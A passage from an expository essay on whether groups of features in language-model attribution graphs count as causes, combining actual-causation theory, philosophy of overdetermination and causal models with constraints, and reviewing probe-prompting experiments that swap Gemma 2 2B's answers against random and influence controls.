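All of this assumes that someone has proposed a group. Causal feature learning works in the opposite direction and builds the coarse variable from the effects. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, put two states of the fine causes in the same class if setting either one gives every outcome the same probability:

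$i_1 \sim i_2$ if and only if $P(j \mid \text{man}(i_1)) = P(j \mid \text{man}(i_2))$ for all outcomes $j$,

where $\text{man}(i)$ means setting the fine variables to $i$. Outcomes also fall into classes. Two outcomes belong together if they are equally likely after every possible intervention. The coarse cause is then the variable whose value is the class, and setting it means choosing any state in that class. Ambiguity can't arise, because every state in a class has the same effects by definition. Merging any further would lose causal information, and any finer division would add none.

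If the outcome is the score, the 128 states of the seven features fall into eight classes, one for each number of active features. If the outcome is the answer, they fall into two classes of 64 states each, one with at least four active features and the other with at most three. Adding an eighth feature that contributes nothing doubles the number of states but adds no classes. Unlike ablating all eight features at once, the method therefore provides a principled way to disregard an irrelevant feature.

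Chalupka and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated experiment with 100 neurons. Images with a horizontal bar made half of the neurons produce a joint pulse with 80% probability, and images with a vertical bar made them produce a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. The other half did not respond to the images but fell into a separate rhythm half of the time. After 10,000 images, the algorithm recovered the four true causes (a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither) and the four true effects. Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split each effect in two because of the irrelevant rhythm. The algorithm avoided this by clustering probabilities of causation.

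Two hundred features that are either on or off have about $10^{60}$ joint states, too many to test one by one, so the method has to assume that similar states have similar effects. Chalupka and colleagues also prove that, in general, states that predict the same outcomes in observed data have the same effects when someone sets them, so one experiment per group of such states is usually enough. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) gives an exception, a set of probabilities for which some states that predict the same outcomes have different effects and some states with the same effects predict different outcomes.

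### Confounding that comes from the grouping

Two variables are confounded if a hidden common cause affects both. Cases where one variable happens to have some value then usually turn out differently from cases where an experimenter sets it to that value. Zhu and colleagues show that merging variables can create this difference when the finer variables are not confounded, and can also remove it when they are.

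In Spirtes and Scheines' cholesterol example, among people who happen to have a medium total, those with high LDL outnumber those with high HDL by 32 to 12, and about 61% of them all have heart disease. If an experimenter produces a medium total by raising HDL, the heart disease rate will be 10%, and if by raising LDL, it will be 80%. An analyst who knew only the total would see that neither rate matches the 61% and would suspect a hidden common cause. The example has no such cause, because nothing besides HDL and LDL influences both the total and heart disease.

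The mix of LDL and HDL can also hide real confounding. Suppose a hidden cause raised the observed rate to 70%. If an experimenter happened to reach the medium total through LDL in six patients out of seven, and through HDL in the seventh, the experiment would also give a rate of 70%.

Merging variables can obscure which one is the cause. In a toy model from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), $X_1$ affects $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ affects $X_2$. Raising the average of the two $X$ variables through $X_1$ changes the average of the $Y$ variables, but raising it through $X_2$ does not. Raising the $Y$ average through $Y_2$ also changes the $X$ average. Supernodes with members in several layers can have the same structure. An early "Texas" feature might promote a late "capital" feature while an early "capital" feature promotes a late "Texas" one. The diagram would then have arrows in both directions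 between the two supernodes, although no feature influences itself.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy they call a natural macro intervention. When the experimenter sets the total, the underlying values must follow their usual distribution at that total. For cholesterol, this means raising LDL in 73% of the patients and HDL in 27%, which gives a risk of 61%, the same as in the observed population. Merging the variables preserves cause-effect relations under interventions of this kind.

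The closest equivalent for features is to copy all the members' activations from another prompt, which keeps them in a mixture the model really produces. The California swap began this way, with values from the Oakland prompt, though Hanna and colleagues then multiplied them by 10. Multiplying a group by −1 is never natural, because activations don't go below zero. In ADAG's study of harmful medical advice, correlations may have been such a poor guide partly because the members of a cluster could vary in any proportion from one rewording to the next, while the developers' experiments multiplied all of them by 0 or 2.

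Natural interventions show what a group does only in its usual mixture. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit because they consider it practically infeasible to work only with unambiguous aggregates. Economists have faced similar limits. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes that an aggregate has a meaningful effect of its own only if its relation to its components is highly constrained. For most supernodes, a claim such as "suppressing the Texas group changes the answer" is therefore complete only with a list of the members and the change made to each.

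## Whether a group can be a cause when none of its members is

The seven features behind "Austin" form a well-defined variable, but that doesn't settle whether they caused the answer as a group. By the but-for test, the group is a cause but no single feature is. The same pattern occurs in landslide elections and firing squads, and philosophers disagree about whether to accept the test's result.

### Decisive after other changes

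The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition of an actual cause in 2001 and tightened it in 2005, in *Causes and Explanations*. It keeps the but-for test but allows the test to run in an altered version of the situation, called a contingency. The actual values of one or more variables are a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The variables did have those values, and the outcome did occur.
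2. In some permitted contingency, changing the variables would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller set of these variables meets the first two conditions.

The third condition is minimality. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, explains that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

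The difficult part is deciding which contingencies to permit. The 2005 version permits setting some other variables $W$ to any values $w$, with two restrictions. Changing the candidate cause $X$ to some other value $x'$ must then remove the outcome $\varphi$:

$[X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.

The outcome must also still occur under the contingency when $X$ keeps its actual value, even if we make only some of the changes to $W$ and hold any of the remaining variables at their actual values.

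To apply this to feature 1, let $W$ be features 2, 3 and 4, all switched off. The score is then 4, and the answer is still "Austin". Switching off feature 1 as well lowers the score to 3, and the rival wins. If feature 1 stays active, switching off none, one, two or three of the features in $W$ gives a score of 7, 6, 5 or 4, so the answer stays "Austin". Feature 1 is therefore a cause, and so is each of the other six, since all seven are alike.

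The requirement about making only some of the changes deals with an example from Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In fact, A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death because it would have been decisive if B had shot and C hadn't. For A's loading to count under the 2005 definition, the prisoner must also die when A loads the gun but neither B nor C shoots. He wouldn't, so A's loading is not a cause. A feature would be like A's loading if it could affect the answer only through a later feature that stayed inactive.

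Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far each cause is from being decisive. A cause's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before one vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each majority voter's responsibility is 1. Each of the seven features has a responsibility of 1/4, because three others have to change before the outcome depends on it.

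These degrees add up to 1.75 for the seven features, so they are not shares of the credit, even though each feature supplied exactly a seventh of the score. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also notes that a degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1.

Every feature also counts as a cause under Richard Wright's NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. For example, features 1 to 4 are sufficient for "Austin", but features 2 to 4 are not, so feature 1 is a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, builds a definition on this test and proves that a cause under it is always the setting of a single variable, so a group could never be a cause when none of its members is.

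A drawback of the 2005 definition is that it can count an event as a cause because of what would happen in circumstances very different from the actual ones. Halpern describes an election in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. The definition counts only A's voters as causes of A's victory. If there is also a candidate C, whom nobody votes for, B's voters become causes too, although few people would say that their votes helped A to win. They count as causes because, in a contingency where eight of A's voters switch to C, A leads C by 9 to 8, and a B voter who switched to C would produce a tie.

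### Holding the facts fixed

Halpern's 2015 definition permits only contingencies that hold other variables fixed at their actual values.

Freezing is useful when one cause has a backup. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the shattering doesn't depend on it, whichever facts we freeze.

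The same reasoning would identify a feature that suppresses a backup feature. Ablating the first feature alone would release the backup, so the answer might not change. Holding the backup at zero during the ablation would reveal the first feature's role. Ameisen and colleagues' constrained patching similarly prevents features inside a range of layers from reacting to an intervention.

Freezing doesn't make any of the seven features a cause on its own, because none of them is a backup. If feature 1 is removed and the other six are frozen at their actual, active values, the score is 6, which is still enough to produce the answer. Under the 2015 definition, no set of one, two or three features is a cause. Any set of four is a cause, because removing all four lowers the score to 3 and flips the answer, and removing fewer of them doesn't. There are 35 ways to choose four features from seven, so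 the answer has 35 causes. Removing all seven also flips the answer, but the full set fails the minimality condition because it contains these smaller causes.

Halpern calls each member of a cause "part of a cause" and suggests that everyday talk of causes often refers to such parts. Feature 1 is part of 20 of the 35 causes. He also proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause by itself under the 2005 one. So the two definitions agree on which of the seven features are involved and differ only on whether each is a cause by itself.

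How far a group can be trimmed depends on the strength of the rival:

| Rival's score | Active features needed for "Austin" | Causes on the 2015 definition | Responsibility of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 7 | each feature by itself | 1 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 21 pairs | 1/2 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 35 sets of four | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | all seven together | 1/7 |

The full group is thus the cause only when any one feature would have been enough. This is a problem for anyone who wants to justify a supernode by calling it the cause of the answer, because features are grouped into a supernode by what they have in common, but the size of a minimal cause depends on how narrowly the answer beat its alternatives.

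### Moving the boundary

If one on/off variable replaces the seven features, with "on" meaning that all seven are active and "off" that none is, switching it off lowers the score from 7 to 0. The group is then a but-for cause, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all versions of the definition. Minimality doesn't rule out the group, because it can only remove variables that the model contains, and this model no longer contains the individual features.

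A group doesn't always pass the but-for test, however. Suppose a researcher groups features 1, 2 and 3 and leaves the others separate. Switching off the group leaves a score of 4, so "Austin" still wins and the group fails the test. On the 2015 definition, the group is part of four causes, each consisting of the group and one of the remaining features. Features 4 to 7 together form a fifth cause.

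The choice of group can also affect whether a feature outside it is a cause. Suppose the group contains features 1 to 6 and can only be on or off. With the group on, the answer is "Austin" whether or not feature 7 is active, and with the group off, the rival wins either way. Feature 7 is exactly like the six features in the group, but no contingency makes it decisive, so it is not a cause even on the permissive 2005 definition. If the group's variable instead counts its active members, a contingency can set the count to 3, which makes feature 7 decisive and gives it a responsibility of 1/2.

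Halpern discusses a similar case in which two companies pollute a river and the fish die. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms would have been enough to kill the fish. A is a cause on every version of the definition. B is not a cause on the 2015 version, and on the earlier versions it is a cause only if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, an amount that would have killed the fish only when combined with B's. Halpern notes that the law would usually treat B as contributing to the harm, and doubts that this should depend on what A could have dumped. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* similarly finds that when one voter in an election casts a block of votes, whether a second voter counts as a cause depends on whether the first can split the block.

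Real features have unequal edges, so they resemble the companies more than the voters. A strong feature may be a but-for cause by itself, while a weaker one may not be a cause under the strict definition even though it added to the score. Whether the weaker feature counts as a cause then depends on whether the model of the situation allows the strong feature to be partly active.

### The whole, each part, or the parts together

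Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, considers two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. On the view he calls collectivism, the larger event made up of both throws caused the shattering, but neither throw did. On what he calls individualism, each throw was a cause. He reports that J. L. Mackie and David Lewis (in Lewis's 1986 postscript on redundant causation) found intuitions about such cases unclear and chose collectivism for theoretical reasons.

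The main reason for collectivism is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. The window would still have shattered if either throw had been missing, but not if both had. Collectivism therefore lets someone keep this simple test and still say that the two throws together caused the shattering. Applied to the features, it implies that the supernode is a cause and its individual members are not.

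Schaffer objects that collectivists can't explain where the whole gets its power. If each rock caused nothing, it is a mystery how the two together could shatter a window. If each rock caused part of the shattering, it is hard to deny that it was a cause, especially as that part would have been enough by itself. A collectivist about features can answer the first point by saying that each feature adds 1 to the score and that the score determines the answer. The second point is weaker for features than for rocks, because one feature alone would give a score of only 1, and the rival would win.

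Each rock was sufficient but not necessary, whereas each feature is neither. Schaffer mentions a roof that rests on ten columns when any five would hold it up. Those columns can be divided into two sufficient sets, but the seven features can't, because each set would need four. Mackie's example of a sledgehammer flattening a chestnut is a better match, because a somewhat lighter blow would also have flattened it.

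A more serious difficulty for collectivism is saying which group is the cause. Every set of four or more features passes the but-for test, and still passes if an irrelevant feature is added. A collectivist can require the set to be minimal, but 35 overlapping sets would still qualify, with no reason to prefer the one the researcher drew.

Individualism avoids having to choose. Schaffer argues for it partly on the grounds that people use causes to predict, explain and control effects and to hold someone responsible. Someone who knows that one rock is on its way can predict that the window will shatter. This argument from prediction doesn't apply to the features, because knowing that feature 1 is active doesn't let anyone predict "Austin" without some idea of the others. The argument from control applies better, since throwing a rock harder makes the window shatter more violently and making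 a feature more active raises the score.

The philosopher D. H. Mellor defended collectivism by arguing that a cause must make its effect more likely, which neither rock does when the other is certain to break the window. Schaffer replies that causes can lower the probability of their effects, for instance when a weak thrower gets in the way of a stronger one. In a language model, whether a single feature meets Mellor's requirement depends on how the output is selected. If the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, removing one feature doesn't change the probability that it outputs "Austin". If it samples from its probabilities, each feature raises that probability from 92% to 97%, so each meets the requirement.

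Schaffer also argues that a complete process connects each rock to the window. Philosophers commonly use such processes to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, so he thinks they should settle the case of the two rocks too. Each of the seven features has an edge into the score, which is as complete a process as an attribution graph can contain. But far too many features have some path to the output for all of them to count as causes. Schaffer recognises this problem in ordinary cases, where a dog barking in the distance sends a little sound towards a murder victim, and he excludes contributions that are inessential to the process. An individualist about features would need a similar cutoff, and most graphs have no natural place for one.

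Explaining the exact outcome doesn't remove the need for a group. A philosopher can define the window's shattering in enough detail to say that each rock was necessary for it, as Bunzl did in 1979. By the same reasoning, each feature was necessary for a score of exactly 7, but so was any feature that changed the score by a thousandth, just as the bark would be a cause of the murder's happening exactly as it did.

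In his last argument, Schaffer notes that people told about nine riflemen tend to think each one caused the prisoner's death, while people told about one firing squad tend to think of the squad as the cause. He attributes this to the rules of conversation, because mentioning the squad sets the topic and bringing up a single rifleman then sounds like a correction. A diagram with one box for seven features also sets the topic, so the drawing alone may create the impression that the box is the cause and its members aren't.

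On a third view, the features cause the answer together without forming a further thing that causes it. Similarly, four people can carry a piano although none of them carries it, and the team is not a fifth carrier. The 2015 definition fits this view well because it treats a cause as just a set of variables with their values. This still leaves the problem of the 35 equally good sets. One reply is to accept them all, since an event can have many causes. Another is that some causal questions have no definite answer. Swanson argues for such indeterminacy in *Indeterminacy in Causation* and thinks it allows new ways to treat symmetrical cases like the two rocks. On that approach, it might be definite that the seven features included a cause of "Austin" but indefinite which of them belonged to it.

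Much of the disagreement seems to come from using "cause" for two different relations. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that philosophers use two concepts of cause that they need to keep apart, but it doesn't take sides on which matters more. Each of the seven features contributed to the answer, but none made a difference to it. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, similarly doubts that there is a single causal relation for a theory to capture. The distinction matters in practice for attribution graphs, because edges record contributions while ablations measure differences. A supernode can collect many contributions without making a difference, as the group of three did.

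### A cause that fits its effect

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the effect depended on and nothing more. In his best-known example, a pigeon that pecks at red things is shown a scarlet triangle. It pecks because the triangle is red. "Because it is scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, and "because it is coloured" is too general.

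James Woodward and, separately, Christian List and Peter Menzies developed the idea in terms of what would happen under changes. Put simply, the effect should occur when the cause is present and should not occur when the cause is absent. The seven features make it possible to check this exactly, by counting the 128 combinations of features being on or off:

| Candidate cause | Combinations where it is present | Present, but the rival wins | Absent, but "Austin" wins |
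|---|---|---|---|
| all seven active | 1 | 0 | 63 |
| features 1 to 4 active | 8 | 0 | 56 |
| at least four active | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| at least one active | 127 | 63 | 0 |

Only "at least four active" has no exceptions. It also matches the two classes that Chalupka and colleagues' method would form if the answer were used as the outcome. "All seven active" correctly describes the features on this prompt, but it is too specific, like "scarlet". Each of the 35 minimal causes is also too specific, because the model could have answered "Austin" with a different four active.

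Proportionality thus lets us say that the group can still be the cause of "Austin", because enough of its members were active and not because all of them were. We also no longer have to choose between the 35 sets, since the condition is met if any one of them is fully active. Schaffer notes that a collective cause can be an either-or fact like this if causes are facts and not events.

"At least four active" may only restate that the features gave "Austin" enough support to win. The threshold is four because the rival scored 3.5. On a prompt where the rival scored 5.5, the proportional cause would be "at least six active", even if the seven features behaved the same way. A proportional cause therefore depends on the rival's score as well as the group, so a supernode label such as "say Austin" can't specify it.

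Which cause is proportional also depends on the effect. If the effect is a score of exactly 7, then "all seven active" is proportional and "at least four active" is too general. Proportionality is best understood as a guide to explaining a chosen effect usefully. It would be hard to accept as a strict requirement on causes, because it would mean that the triangle's being scarlet had no part in making the pigeon peck.

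### Does the group do the same work twice?

If the seven features account for the score, the group may seem to contribute nothing further. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument about minds and brains, known as the exclusion argument. If a brain state is sufficient for an action, then a distinct mental state either does nothing or causes the action a second time over. Trenton Merricks applied similar reasoning to ordinary objects. If the atoms that supposedly make up a baseball shatter a window by acting together, the baseball itself adds nothing to the effect, and Merricks concludes that there is no reason to believe in baseballs.

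For supernodes, the argument would be that the features cause the answer "Austin", so either the group causes nothing or the answer has two sufficient causes. *Overdetermination and Elimination* points out that Kim and Merricks both have to rule out weak overdetermination, in which an effect has two distinct sufficient causes but one depends on the other. It isn't obvious what would be wrong with weak overdetermination. Two unconnected assassins firing at the same instant would be a remarkable coincidence, but there is no coincidence when one cause depends on the other, as a sum of 7 depends on its seven terms each being 1.

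Schaffer makes a similar reply to Kim. When a large rock breaks a window, its eastern and western halves may each have been enough to break it, and their arriving together needs no special explanation. He adds that a whole is not distinct from its parts, so listing both does not add a redundant cause.

However, pointing to the dependence may not be a complete answer. *Overdetermination and causal connections* (2025) argues that several popular accounts of which relations make double causation harmless have counterexamples, and that what matters is how the causes are connected. For a sum of activations, the connection is clear because every effect of the group runs along its members' edges. This supports treating the group as a summary of its members' effects. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the group adds some influence of its own, but using supernodes doesn't require that claim.

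Woodward's interventionist reply rejects an earlier step in the argument. The claim that the group does nothing beyond its members sounds like the result of an experiment in which a researcher holds all the members fixed, changes the group and finds no effect. Such experiments make sense for separate causes. To find out whether coffee harms the heart, a researcher should hold smoking fixed, because coffee drinkers may also smoke more. But nobody can change the sum of seven activations while holding all seven fixed. Since that experiment is impossible, it can't provide evidence that the group is not a cause.

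### Putting a sum and its parts in one model

Because of the same impossibility, an ordinary causal model should not include both the group and its members. An experimenter must be able to set every variable in such a model independently. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of setting LDL cholesterol to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180, which is inconsistent because 120 and 70 make 190. Likewise, no one can set all seven features to 1 and their sum $G$ to 3.

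They solve this by adding constraints to a causal model's variables and equations, which they describe as formalising many of Woodward's suggestions. Constraints specify which combinations of values are possible at all. A constraint such as $G = X_1 + \dots + X_7$ holds by definition, not through cause and effect. A variable like $G$ needs no causal equation, because the constraint determines its value.

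Constraints alone would make it impossible to intervene on $G$. As a simpler example, suppose a model contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the weather fixes the Celsius value at 35. Setting the Fahrenheit value to 104 requires a Celsius value of 40, but the equation for Celsius still sets it to 35. No possible state satisfies both requirements, so in the formal semantics any claim about what would happen is trivially true, including that a patient gets heatstroke and that the patient doesn't.

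Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation called disconnection, which removes a variable's causal equation so that the constraints determine its value. Once Celsius is disconnected, setting Fahrenheit to 104 gives 40 degrees Celsius, and the model correctly predicts heatstroke. To intervene on a whole, a researcher must likewise say which of its parts are free to change.

For the seven features, the prompt normally sets every $X_i$ to 1. Suppose a researcher sets $G$ to 3 and disconnects some of the features, each of which can be only on or off:

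| Features disconnected | Possible states when $G$ is 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| three | 0 | no meaningful result |
| four | 1 | the rival |
| five | 5 | the rival |
| six | 15 | the rival |
| all seven | 35 | the rival |

If only three features are free to change, the other four keep the sum at 4 or more, so it can't be 3. If four are free, all four must be off for the sum to be 3. If all seven are free, any three can be active, which makes the intervention ambiguous in Spirtes and Scheines' sense. A claim about such an intervention is true only if it holds in every possible state. "The rival wins" holds in all 35, so the ambiguity doesn't affect this answer. If feature 1 also affected another part of the network, that effect would be undetermined, because feature 1 is active in only 15 of the 35 states.

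Disconnection can also distinguish different ways of making the same change. Beckers and colleagues describe a point by its Cartesian coordinates, $X$ and $Y$, and also by its polar coordinates, distance from the origin and angle. One way to set $X$ to a new value is to move the point horizontally, which keeps $Y$ fixed. Another is to move it along the line through the origin, which keeps the angle fixed. If $X$ and $Y$ were the activations of two features, the first move would change only one feature, and the second would scale both by the same factor, as researchers usually do when they steer a supernode. A model with constraints can represent both interventions and show that they lead to different states.

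In the combined model, a group can be a cause without contradiction even when none of its members is. Setting $X_1$ to 0 makes $G$ equal to 6, and the answer is still "Austin". Setting $G$ to 3 with all seven features disconnected makes the rival win. The group passes the but-for test and no single member does, although the group and its members are in the same model and the group has no edges of its own. This is possible because setting $G$ to 3 changes at least four features.

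The method can combine any fine model with a coarse model that abstracts it, by treating the map between them as a constraint. A feature graph and a supernode diagram could therefore be parts of one model if the supernodes were well-defined variables. Beckers and colleagues leave for later work a systematic account of which interventions are meaningful and a full treatment of approximate constraints, which they only sketch. Most supernodes could at best satisfy a constraint approximately.

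### What depends on the choice of variables

Halpern and Pearl stress that causality is relative to a model. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that justifying the model is therefore especially important, and that researchers have taken only preliminary steps towards principles for doing so. For features, choosing a model includes choosing the dictionary size, the group boundaries and the values that an intervention may give an activation.

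Suppose a larger dictionary splits each of the seven features into ten, each of which adds 0.1 to the score. The total is still 7, and the language model hasn't changed. But 35 features must now be removed before the score no longer exceeds the rival's 3.5. Each cause under the 2015 definition is therefore a set of 35 features, and there are about $10^{20}$ such sets. The table compares this case with other ways of describing the same computation, all with a rival score of 3.5.

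| Variables in the model | Causes on the 2015 definition | Responsibility of one ungrouped feature |
|---|---|---|
| seven features, on or off | 35 sets of four | 1/4 |
| seven features that steering can also set to −1 | 21 pairs | 1/2 |
| features 1 to 3 in an on/off group, four separate | 5 sets | 1/2 |
| features 1 to 6 in an on/off group, one separate | the group alone | 0 |
| features 1 to 6 in a group with a count, one separate | the group alone | 1/2 |
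| seventy features, each a tenth as strong | about $10^{20}$ sets of 35 | 1/35 |

Researchers therefore cannot compare a feature's degree of responsibility, such as 1/4, across dictionaries or diagrams. It can be useful for comparing features within one model, if the model treats them all in the same way.

Variables that describe how the answer came about can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. Halpern's example is a forest fire started by both lightning and a dropped match, when either would have been enough. Under the 2015 definition, neither is a cause by itself. But if the model has separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", a researcher can hold the first two at 0, their actual values. Removing the lightning then prevents the fire in the model, so the lightning becomes a cause. Halpern considers this reasonable because someone who includes these variables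 presumably cares how the fire started.

The same can be done with a separate variable for each possible number of active features. If the variables for four, five and six active features are held at 0, then after feature 1 is removed, seven features are no longer active and nothing else can produce "Austin". Each feature is then a cause by itself. This result depends on a strange state in which six features are active but the variable for "six active" is 0. A researcher could reasonably refuse to consider that state, and it would be impossible under constraints that tie these variables to the features by definition.

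The results of interventions on the features do not depend on these choices. Removing any four of the original seven changes the answer, whether a diagram shows seven nodes, two groups or a single box. A diagram may be too coarse to show this result, but the result is still true. Grouping doesn't change the features' contributions to the score either, which still add up to 7. So a researcher who reports that a group caused an answer should also report how much each member contributed and which removals changed the answer, because those findings hold even if someone else groups the features differently.

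## How to test whether a grouping is justified

A grouping is justified only if it predicts the results of experiments better than an arbitrary grouping would. Readability is not enough, because eight labelled boxes are easier to read than 400 nodes whatever the boxes contain. Showing that steering the whole group has an effect is not enough either, because altering dozens of features at once disturbs the model and will usually change something.

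### Criteria for choosing variables

Choosing how to group contributors is a case of what philosophers of science call the problem of variable choice. James Woodward's account of explanation relies on what would happen under interventions. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014), Franklin-Hall objects that this account doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables, so it can't show that coarse explanations are sometimes the best ones.

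*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists seven criteria that Woodward proposed in 2016. The right-hand column below applies them to groups of features, which Woodward did not discuss.

| Woodward's criterion | What it requires of a group of features |
|---|---|
| Variables are well-defined targets for interventions | "Halve the group" has a clear meaning |
| Changing them has unambiguous effects | Any member activations that give the same group value have the same effects |
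| Experimenters can change them independently | No feature belongs to two groups |
| They satisfy the causal Markov condition | With a group's direct causes held fixed, changes further upstream don't affect it |
| Their relations are close to deterministic | Later groups vary little when the earlier groups' values stay the same |
| Their relations are stable across background conditions | The group has the same effects on new prompts |
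| The graph shows causal dependence accurately | An arrow connects two groups only if changing one changes the other |

The Markov condition is easy to test on the Dallas prompt. A researcher could hold the "Texas" group fixed, change the Dallas features, and see whether the score of "Austin" changes. It should, because Lindsey and colleagues found a direct path from Dallas to Austin. A diagram without an arrow for that path would therefore fail the test.

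The criteria don't single out one correct set of variables. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* denies that nature provides such a set, but says people can still criticize a choice of variables if it makes a model's predictions inaccurate, misleading or incomplete. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* judges whether a variable is suitable relative to the other variables in a study. Total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in a study of heart disease, but it might be suitable in another study.

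Rice objects that Woodward's criteria help only people who want causal explanations, and that scientists first have to work with the data and techniques they have. The variables in a good model may therefore be the best available without being the natural ones. The same applies to supernodes, because the features in the dictionary limit how good a group can be.

Woodward's list also doesn't require a comparison with arbitrary sets, although a random set of features might meet several of the criteria. Researchers who want to justify a group should therefore ask four questions:

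- Does it have effects that random or equally influential sets lack?
- Can its members substitute for one another?
- Does it carry over to new prompts?
- Would a rival partition do as well?

### Grouping features by their responses to probes

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested the first question on a large scale. They used Gemma 2 2B and a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. Their method groups features as follows:

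1. Build an attribution graph for a prompt and keep the most influential features until they cover 95% of the total influence.
2. Have a language model pick out the main concepts and write a few probe prompts with a similar structure. For the Dallas prompt, the probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".
3. Measure each feature's activation on every token of the probes. Summarize which tokens it peaks on, how consistent the peaks are, and how widely its activity spreads.
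4. Use fixed thresholds to give the feature one of four roles. It may detect one particular word, respond to several words for one concept, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote a word the model is about to say.
5. Name the feature after the content word on which it is most active. If it promotes a word, name it after the nearest suitable content word within seven tokens.
6. Merge features that have the same role and the same name. Leave out any whose role or name is too inconsistent across the probes.

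The probes help because a feature's activity on one prompt can be misleading. One feature in the Dallas graph is weakly active (3.6) on the word "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On a probe that ends in "the capital city", its activation reaches 63 on the "the" just before "capital", so the method names it "Say (capital)".

After the initial cut, the method ignores the graph's edges, so experiments on the groups' effects are a fairly independent test of them.

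On the Dallas prompt, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting graph has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A public, hand-annotated graph has 21 features in five groups, with scores of 0.70 and 0.30. A graph with over twenty times as many features can be expected to score higher, so the difference doesn't show that the automatic groups are better.

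### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to make the model give the answer to a different question. Their four kinds of question asked for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book a character appears in, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. Each question has an input, an intermediate step and an answer, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin.

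To swap Indiana for Minnesota, for example, they weakened the Indiana groups by adding their contributions to the residual stream multiplied by −2, and strengthened the Minnesota groups by adding theirs multiplied by 20. The model then began its answer with "St", for Saint Paul, instead of "Indianapolis". They let attention change in response, which makes this a harder test than one with frozen attention.

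Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 such interventions in all and compared the groups with two controls:

- The random control uses the same number of features from each layer, drawn from outside all the relevant groups. They tried three random sets for each swap.
- The influence control takes the most influential features in each graph, in order, until their total influence matches that of the groups in the swap.

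The table shows how often the new answer appeared in the model's output.

| Domain | Swaps | Groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the groups carry specific information. (Another table in the paper gives the groups 50.0% for company founders, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The painting result is much weaker. The influence control covered only 56 of the painting swaps. The groups succeeded on 16.1% of those, and the small difference from the control could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Birardi and Paulo suggest the result is weaker because first names such as "Claude" have too many other uses, the groups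 for painters and first names overlap, and error nodes hide more of these graphs.

The scoring is lenient, since a swap succeeds if the new answer, or in most cases just one word of it, appears anywhere in a short continuation. One painting swap counted as a success although the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6% and "Georges", the original answer, remained the most likely. The controls were scored the same way, so leniency can't easily explain the large gaps between them and the swaps, but the success rates don't measure how often the model gave a clean, correct answer.

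Some failed tests also show that a group is mislabeled. Strengthening the "Kansas" groups made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas that isn't the capital. Birardi and Paulo suspect that these features represent cities in Kansas rather than Topeka specifically.

The random control also shows how little it proves to make an answer disappear:

| Domain | Original answer suppressed by groups | Original answer suppressed by random features |
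|---|---|---|
| state capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| painters' first names | 37.8% | 74.4% |

In three of the four domains, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did. Losing the original answer when a supernode is suppressed is therefore weak evidence for the grouping. A change to a particular new answer is much more informative, as when suppressing the "capital" group made Gemma answer "Texas".

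### How much the search adds

The success rates above come from a search. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of the input, intermediate and answer groups and kept the best. If a swap failed at the default strength of 20, they tried strengths from 0.1 upwards. If none of these worked, they tried six more strengths in the range where the model's output changed fastest.

| Domain | All groups at default strength | With strength search | With best combination | With both |
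|---|---|---|---|---|
| state capitals | 31.4% | 43.1% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
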